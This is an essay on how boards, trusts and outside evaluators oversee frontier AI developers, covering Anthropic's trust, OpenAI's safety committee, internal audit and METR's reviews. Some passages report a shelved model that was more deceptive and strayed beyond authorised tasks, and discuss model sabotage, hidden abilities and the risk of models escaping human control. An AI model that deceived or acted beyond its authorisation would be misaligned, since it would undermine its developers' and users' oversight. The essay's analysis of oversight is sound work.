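Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in it. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026. One seat is empty.

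Stubbs is probably the best equipped to question a technical claim. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce a result when a model answers the same question differently each time. Safety tests have the same problem, since a model that refuses a dangerous request once may accept it on the tenth attempt. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology, so he has experience judging technical work as an outsider.

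Anthropic's independent directors have similar strengths and gaps. Hastings built a technology company, Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's new safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has to decide whether trial results are good enough to put a drug on the market, which is closer to deciding whether to release an AI model than most directors' experience. But his knowledge of medical evidence does not equip him to judge whether Anthropic's researchers tried hard enough to make a model misbehave.

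Amodei's judgment is probably much better than his overseers' on most technical questions, and in Meng and Tian's model their judgment would then count for little. The trustees and independent directors can still ask him to explain himself in plain words, as the non-bankers did on the boards Almandoz and Tilcsik studied. Amodei writes and speaks about AI's dangers more readily than most chief executives, and this should help the board if he is equally open about his own company's models.

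Anthropic must warn the trustees before taking certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of its shares, according to loops. This gives the trust time to act through its directors. The trust also advises the board and management on how to reduce AI's risks, as Anthropic explained when it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee. But according to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

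Anthropic's safety framework has also given the trustees a right to information. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing models for dangerous abilities and on the safeguards required before release. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before acting. The directors and trustees therefore had a chance to object, but the framework did not require their agreement.

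Anthropic has since revised the framework, and its prospectus has not made the board's role in a release much clearer. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. Anthropic's directors don't strictly need one, because any board can tell a chief executive to stop. But without a rule, they have to notice the problem and raise it themselves. Most of what they hear comes from management, although the outside evaluator METR has also reviewed part of the company's account of its risks.

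### Is the trust a real check?

Anthropic argues that the trust's trustees can weigh the public's interests fairly because they have no money in the company. Directors who own shares gain when a model sells well, which gives them one reason to conceal or ignore risk and may incline them to believe a chief executive who says the model is safe. Trustees without that financial interest have less reason to accept the assurance too easily.

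Anthropic's lawyers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company saw the trust as a kind of experiment. That description is fair. No earlier company as valuable as Anthropic has let trustees with no shares choose most of its board, so there is no record of whether such trustees stand up to a founder.

Critics doubt the trustees' independence as well as their power. Frazier calls the structure a gamble on the character of five people and points out that the founders helped select the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors, so the founders' influence should fade. But trustees may keep appointing people who think like them.

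Cuéllar's case also complicates the claim that trustees have no financial interest. In August 2026 he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, joining the management he had overseen. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But if trustees can expect well-paid jobs at the company, they have a financial reason not to annoy its chief executive. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before joining Anthropic would reduce this problem.

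Mowshowitz objects that the trust's expertise seems to be in good governance generally, not AI safety. Bernanke and Fontaine could probably tell if Amodei were misusing money or neglecting national security, but would find it much harder to tell if he were relying on a weak test. Anthropic could answer that the trust's job is to choose good directors, not to judge models. That answer would be more convincing if any of the directors the trust chose had worked on AI safety.

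Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter raise a different concern, that guardians of this kind can harm investors. If the trust's directors delay a model for six months over a danger that turns out to be imaginary, the lost sales hurt the shareholders but not the trustees. The trustees might also use their position to pursue their own causes, and public investors could not vote them out. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, so people who buy the shares accept some of this risk.

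The objection has financial merit, but a guardian who never cost the shareholders anything would be of little use against technology risk, because somebody has to be willing to make shareholders worse off when a product would harm the public far more than it costs the company. Fried and Reiter's concern is more troubling when combined with Mowshowitz's. Trustees who cannot judge the technology could delay safe models and let dangerous ones through, which would harm both investors and the public.

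The best evidence that the trust affects releases comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, and the trustees reportedly encouraged this limit. If so, they knew about the model before its release and took part in the most important decision about it, so they were more involved than OpenAI's outside directors were in the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

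But encouraging a decision is different from overruling one, and Amodei, who had been warning about dangerous AI abilities for years, may have wanted a limited release from the start. We would learn much more about the trust from a case where he wanted to sell a model widely and the trustees persuaded or forced him not to, but there is no public example of this. Amodei and the trustees have either agreed on every important release or settled their disagreements in private.

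### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by contrast, is not an AI researcher, but some of the people who oversee him are. OpenAI has also written down more clearly what they can do about a particular model.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, had to be satisfied that the change would not betray the non-profit's purpose, and OpenAI signed an agreement with him setting out how the Foundation would keep control.

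According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the agreement with California, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

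The last part matters because it lets the committee use its own judgment rather than only apply management's rules. Suppose OpenAI's framework limits how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon, and a new model scores just below that limit. Altman could truthfully tell the committee that the model had passed. If the committee could only enforce the framework, it would have to accept that result. Under the agreement, it can decide that the test was too easy or the limit too generous, and stop the release.

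The committee's members need to understand tests to use this power well, and OpenAI has appointed two people who do. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, to keep some distance from the company's commercial aims. Under the California agreement, he may still observe the company's board meetings.

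In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, to its board. He observes the company's board without a vote. When he worked at OpenAI, he helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which has not had a comparable expert since he left in 2024. A chief executive would find it difficult to persuade Kolter or Christiano that a weak test was strong.

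OpenAI's arrangement has weaknesses that Anthropic's avoids. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, also has a financial stake to protect. Its 26% share of OpenAI funds its charitable work, so a halt that reduced the company's value would leave it with less to give away.

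Aprill also thinks the agreement offers better protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But she warns that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little. The agreement sets out what the committee may do, but not how often it meets, how much testing it sees or whether it has ever refused anything.

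The committee also has to know that a release is coming. The Safety Advisory Group consists of employees, and Altman can overrule its advice. Kolter and Christiano would be well placed to judge if the group told the committee about every model and every disagreement with him. If Altman decided what the group shared, Kolter and Christiano could assess only that evidence, but they know what kinds of test to expect and could ask for a missing one.

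### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At most other developers, the board has little or no written role in safety decisions. A study published in December 2025 graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, partly on board oversight. OpenAI scored 90% for this and Anthropic 25%, while nine of the other ten scored 10% or less, including at least two of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The study scored written policies, so a company could score well by describing a committee that approves everything it sees, or poorly even if its directors question every release. OpenAI's directors had excellent oversight on paper in 2023 because they had the power to dismiss Altman. The scores are still informative, because a board with no written role depends on the chief executive to decide when to consult it.

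Some of the scores may be out of date. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which should raise its score if the framework gives the committee a role. OpenAI's framework would probably still score well, and its Foundation has gained an expert, Christiano. The 65-point gap between the two companies also leaves out any powers that Anthropic's trust gets from the charter rather than the framework. I would not infer that OpenAI's oversight is three or four times as good.

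At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's chief executive can overrule Demis Hassabis without waiting for a board meeting. This is a more practical check than most boards provide, and the person exercising it works in technology full time. However, that person is also responsible for Google's profits and may want a model released sooner than Hassabis does. Alphabet's directors are further removed from model testing than its chief executive is.

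Hardly anyone at Meta or xAI can overrule the chief executive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the subject for years, according to Ya Libnan. Those shareholders could not outvote the chief executive. The harm came from social media, not AI models, but the same directors oversee both.

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX's stock market listing left Elon Musk in control. Ya Libnan contrasts this with Anthropic, where seven founders share power. SpaceX's directors would need Musk's consent, in effect, to overrule him for long.

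### Who decided to hold models back?

Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted models for safety reasons, and these decisions are the nearest thing to a test of whether anyone can overrule a chief executive. For example, Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

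The decision would normally have been Altman's under the framework. Jain's explanation refers to the company's own standards, and the SSC's role is not publicly known. The committee may have insisted on the delay, agreed to one management had already chosen, or heard about it afterwards.

The committee's power to halt releases may have mattered even if it never used it. If Altman knew that Kolter and Christiano would halt a model that deceived its users, he would have little reason to propose releasing it. But a committee that always agreed with him would also never halt a release, so outsiders can't tell an effective committee from a passive one by counting the releases it has stopped. They would need to know what it asked for and whether management changed anything in response.

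Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview raises a similar problem, although there is at least a report that the trustees encouraged it. The company also told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators to save computing power for its research and safety priorities. Anthropic gave up some sales by doing this, but the decision is weak evidence of restraint because a company that sells mainly text and code might have made the same choice for business reasons.

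Anthropic may find it harder to hold back a model in future. Mowshowitz reports that its business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also understands the company to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A director who wanted to delay a model would then have to argue against the founders and the business plan, for a decision that could lower the share price, on a technical question that Amodei understands better.

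OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after news of the shelved model. Someone must have decided that the new model was not too deceptive to release. If the SSC examined the evidence for that, it did the job that California's agreement made possible. If it relied on Altman's assurance that the problem was fixed, two of the industry's most qualified overseers were little better placed to judge the model than directors who know nothing about AI.

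## How can a board learn about risk without relying on the chief executive?

Directors can hear about technology risk from internal auditors, a risk officer, engineers, employees with complaints, outside evaluators and advisers they hire themselves. A chief executive can weaken any of these channels without lying, by influencing who does the work, what they may examine or who edits the result.

Several channels for learning about risk are better than one only if they draw on different information. Suppose a board has three, each with a 40% chance of detecting a danger that the chief executive has played down. If they work independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three rely on the same test report from the same managers, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the chance may be little better than 40%.

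### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check how well the company manages risk. They are separate from senior management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Under the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use, the people who make the product are responsible for its risks, specialist teams support and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board whether both groups are doing their jobs.

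Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should have internal auditors. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and the developers do not seem to follow established practice in governing risk. Schuett thinks the auditors could identify practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of current risk, and hear concerns from whistleblowers.

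Much of this auditing requires persistence more than knowledge of machine learning. An auditor could take a developer's last ten releases and check that each went through its safety review, that the testers had the version customers later received, and that nobody changed the pass mark after seeing the scores. An auditor at OpenAI in 2023 could have found out whether GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its review.

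Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot practices that do not work. For example, if the chief executive controls the auditors' budget and promotions, the auditors may spend the year checking travel expenses instead of model tests. A board can make capture harder by appointing the head of audit, setting the budget and approving the list of audit subjects itself.

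Gaps in the auditors' ability are harder to fix, especially when the chief executive is a technical expert. An auditor can confirm that a team ran the test its policy requires but may not be able to judge whether the test was any good. The chief executive will also have a fluent answer to any criticism the auditor raises.

Studies of other kinds of company, cited by Schuett, link internal audit to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and, where the auditors examine computer systems, better information security. But well-run companies may have both better auditors and fewer problems, so the audits may not be the cause. Schuett knew of no study of internal audit's benefits and limits at frontier AI developers.

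Expert colleagues could do some of the same work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines the danger that the company's models might sabotage people's work. It includes one review from inside the company and another from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Researchers inside the company can probably judge the science better than most auditors, but their review is internal audit in Schuett's sense only if they answer to the directors.

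### Risk officers, engineers and whistleblowers

Auditors mostly examine what has already happened, while a risk officer can hear about a plan to loosen a safeguard before anyone carries it out. But a risk officer normally works for the chief executive. Anthropic's 2024 framework had the safety officer decide on releases jointly with the chief executive, so an officer who warned the board about a release would have been criticising a decision he or she had helped make.

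A board can give the officer more independence by requiring its consent before anyone dismisses or demotes the officer, and by meeting the officer regularly without the chief executive. If these meetings happen every quarter, the officer doesn't have to request one, which would look like an accusation against the chief executive.

Directors can also meet the engineers who ran the tests. These conversations are most likely to reveal doubts and disagreements that were left out of the summarised results. A chief executive can spoil the meetings by choosing who attends, rehearsing the answers or asking afterwards what everyone said. The directors should therefore choose the engineers themselves, and include someone who argued against the release. Directors do not need technical knowledge to ask what the engineers would have done with another month.

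Engineers are not neutral. They may own shares or admire the chief executive, and OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with Sam Altman in 2023. Directors who talk to a few engineers may also believe whoever speaks best.

A confidential way to complain can reveal deliberate misconduct, such as a skipped review or an altered result. It helps much less with a danger that nobody in the company has noticed or that everyone has come to accept. It also fails if complaints go to a manager who reports to the chief executive, or if employees expect to be fired, as David Lochridge was at OceanGate. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committees of listed American companies have had to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting.

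### What the law sends to directors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does something similar for AI. Large frontier developers must let employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents report a catastrophic danger anonymously. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a chief executive who kept such a report from the board would be breaking the law. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. The main gap is that the law may not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties.

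New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the state. The reports do not automatically go to directors, but directors can ask for copies. Under a similar rule, Cruise's board could have had a written account of the dragged pedestrian within days. But a filing can leave out the main fact, as Cruise's false report to federal investigators did.

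Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much directors learn from these audits will depend on what the auditors examine and whether the board or management chooses them.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to Schuett's proposal. Companies that sign it agree to make a board committee or another independent body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. They also agree to give that body assurance, through internal audit or an equivalent, that their risk management is adequate.

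These rules make it easier for directors to learn of a danger and harder for them to ignore it. Under the Caremark duty, directors of Delaware companies must respond to warnings, and a board that received a file of employees' reports every quarter would find it difficult to argue that it had not been warned.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A board can learn about risk from outside evaluators, who do not work for the chief executive and can know the technology just as well. Anthropic's dealings with METR are the best-documented example at an AI developer, because METR has published its criticisms.

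Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the company's models up to July 15. Part of it assesses the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. It concluded that the risk was low, up from very low in its previous report in February.

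*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of this argument. The reviewers' only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning but had to take most of its factual claims on trust.

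Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

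A manager could truthfully tell the board that METR agreed the risk was low, but directors most need to know why it was low. Good safeguards may keep the risk low, but if it is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve.

METR had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. It criticised the small sample, wording and coarse questions in Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the models. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Few directors would find a mistake like that, which is a good reason to have someone else read the evidence.

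METR got much more information for its next two publications, both from November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the other publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the assessment contained redactions.

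In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares how the public and private versions of the August report described the extent to which AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was, a small but clear case of filtering.

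### Do the directors get these findings directly?

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets a director inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. Anthropic's directors can therefore ask for the internal report and the redacted evidence instead of relying on the public version. This right is most useful to directors who know that a fuller version exists, which they can learn from METR's published notes on redactions.

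An in-person briefing from METR to the board, with no managers present, would be better still, but there is no public account of one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the work mainly as a way for the company to be accountable to the public when it cannot publish everything. A director could invite METR in and ask what it would have written without the redactions.

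METR now has more freedom to publish what it finds at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, which METR had agreed to do under older terms, although Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. On October 15, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes under the new terms. Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

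A month earlier, when Dario Amodei proposed the arrangement, he compared it to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argued at the time, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small and too close to the company to be one, and pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and such ties to a client might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. METR also discloses that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

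METR's willingness to publish criticism is some evidence against this. But METR has agreed each time with Anthropic's main conclusion about the level of risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether friendship or fear of losing access influenced that. Gyges's point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic's board could partly address this by ruling that only the independent directors may end METR's access.

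Even a fully independent evaluator may not know how large the risk is. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that people were talking about "auditing" before the science could support it. Accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI model would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on the existing tests may just have learned to do well on tests. Directors should therefore ask evaluators how sure they are and what would change their minds.

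A board can also hire its own adviser for a narrower job, such as repeating the one test a release depends on. The adviser is independent of the chief executive unless the chief executive recommended the adviser, negotiated the terms or decides which files to hand over. A board that doesn't know what to ask for may waste the money, as the expert directors in *Inexpert Supervision* warned. One cheap remedy is to pay a specialist for an afternoon to criticise the questions the directors plan to ask management.

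### When a rule discourages bad news

Rules about what must happen after a bad test result can affect whether anyone reports it. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, relied on what the company calls "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model's abilities passed a certain level.

The company replaced this framework in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's main reason was that slowing down alone might let less responsible developers take the lead. Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher levels, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause.

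Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new framework, has said he felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. His account is evidence of temptation, but it does not show that anyone hid a result. He was defending a change he had pushed for, which gave him a reason to stress the old framework's faults, but his remarks were also unflattering to his employer.

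Suppose the testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a risk threshold. If reporting that estimate would halt sales for six months, they will want to run another test first, and perhaps another after that, whereas they could report it right away if the only consequence were a longer report.

Anthropic now publishes reports that are meant to describe the risk, however high it is, without promising to stop unilaterally. This should make the reports more honest, but it gives directors more to do. Under the old rules, a director who understood nothing about the tests could still ask whether the company had crossed a threshold and kept its promise to stop. Now someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and a board will be inclined to defer to an expert chief executive on that question.

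A milder consequence might preserve some of both advantages. The board could require a special meeting within a week whenever anyone responsible for testing thinks it at least 25% likely that a model has crossed a threshold. A meeting is a small burden, so nobody has much reason to avoid one, and the directors hear about a possible crossing before it is confirmed. They could also assign the judgment to people whom a delay would not hurt, such as outside evaluators.

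Reporting rules can restrain management too. Karnofsky recalled that after Anthropic published a report on one set of safeguards in 2025, colleagues who wanted to change those safeguards were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### Could AI tools close the gap?

A director can now give a long technical report to an AI model and ask it to explain the terms, compare the tests with last year's and suggest what is missing. This could help a director who would otherwise have read only the summary. But the chief executive has the same tools, and having them may change what he tells the board.

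Ferreira and Li describe their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026), as the first formal analysis of how AI affects boards. In their model, a chief executive looks for business opportunities and has to judge each one. When one is too difficult, he can ask the directors for help, but asking makes him look less able, so they become more likely to replace him. He can also consult AI privately, at almost no cost.

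The chief executive in the model judges half of all problems correctly on his own. If an AI agent could solve 60% of the problems he misjudges, only 20% of all problems would remain that neither could solve. He would then have much less reason to tell the board anything. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which is less likely to dismiss him, so that he will keep talking to it. He becomes more entrenched and accepts lower pay in return for the safer job.

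Giving AI to the directors as well reduces this effect, but reverses it only if AI improves their abilities considerably more than the chief executive's. That could happen if AI is best at explaining things to people who know little about them. However, a technically expert chief executive may get more out of the same tool because he can tell when it is wrong.

The model is about judging deals, and Ferreira and Li do not consider harm to the public. It also assumes that the chief executive comes to the board for advice, which an expert might rarely do on a technical matter even without AI. Better tools for directors will not help much if they cause the chief executive to share less with them, but for these reasons that warning applies only partly to technology risk.

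AI advice may also make directors less likely to admit ignorance. In an experiment that Ferreira and Li cite, people who had AI advice available largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered far more questions, were right less often and felt much more confident. The director in *Inexpert Supervision* obtained an outside security review by admitting ignorance. A plausible summary from an AI model might have removed the worry that prompted the review.

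AI tools are also limited to the documents that directors have. They may detect that a report omits a standard test, but they cannot supply a result that directors were never sent. At an AI developer, the tool may be the company's own product. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes a review by Claude, the company's model, of its misalignment assessment. Claude may well have found mistakes, but directors should not rely on its reassurance when its trustworthiness is in question.

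### Can a board ask for too much?

More reports can leave a board knowing less. A director reading at two minutes a page would need more than six hours to finish Anthropic's 186-page August report. A chief executive could hide a bad result by sending the directors more than they have time to read. The directors would then be like Milgrom's buyer, who can examine only a few of the facts, except that the board has caused the problem itself.

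Writing reports for the board also takes time that a small team could spend testing models. Karnofsky worried that heavy requirements would distract safety staff from more important work and encourage others to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

If a board probes too much, it may also find less. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who expects the board to interfere tells it less. The independent channels can supply what he withholds, but engineers can respond in the same way. If every doubt in an internal message might reach the directors, some people will stop writing their doubts down, and auditors and evaluators will have less to read.

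Boards can limit these drawbacks by asking for a short, fixed set of facts: which tests the engineers completed, which reviews they skipped or postponed, and which objections remain unresolved. Someone other than the chief executive should compile these facts, and the directors can follow up on one or two of them with the people involved. Directors would also learn from the list of completed tests which results exist, and in the models based on Dye's work, that knowledge alone makes a chief executive withhold less.
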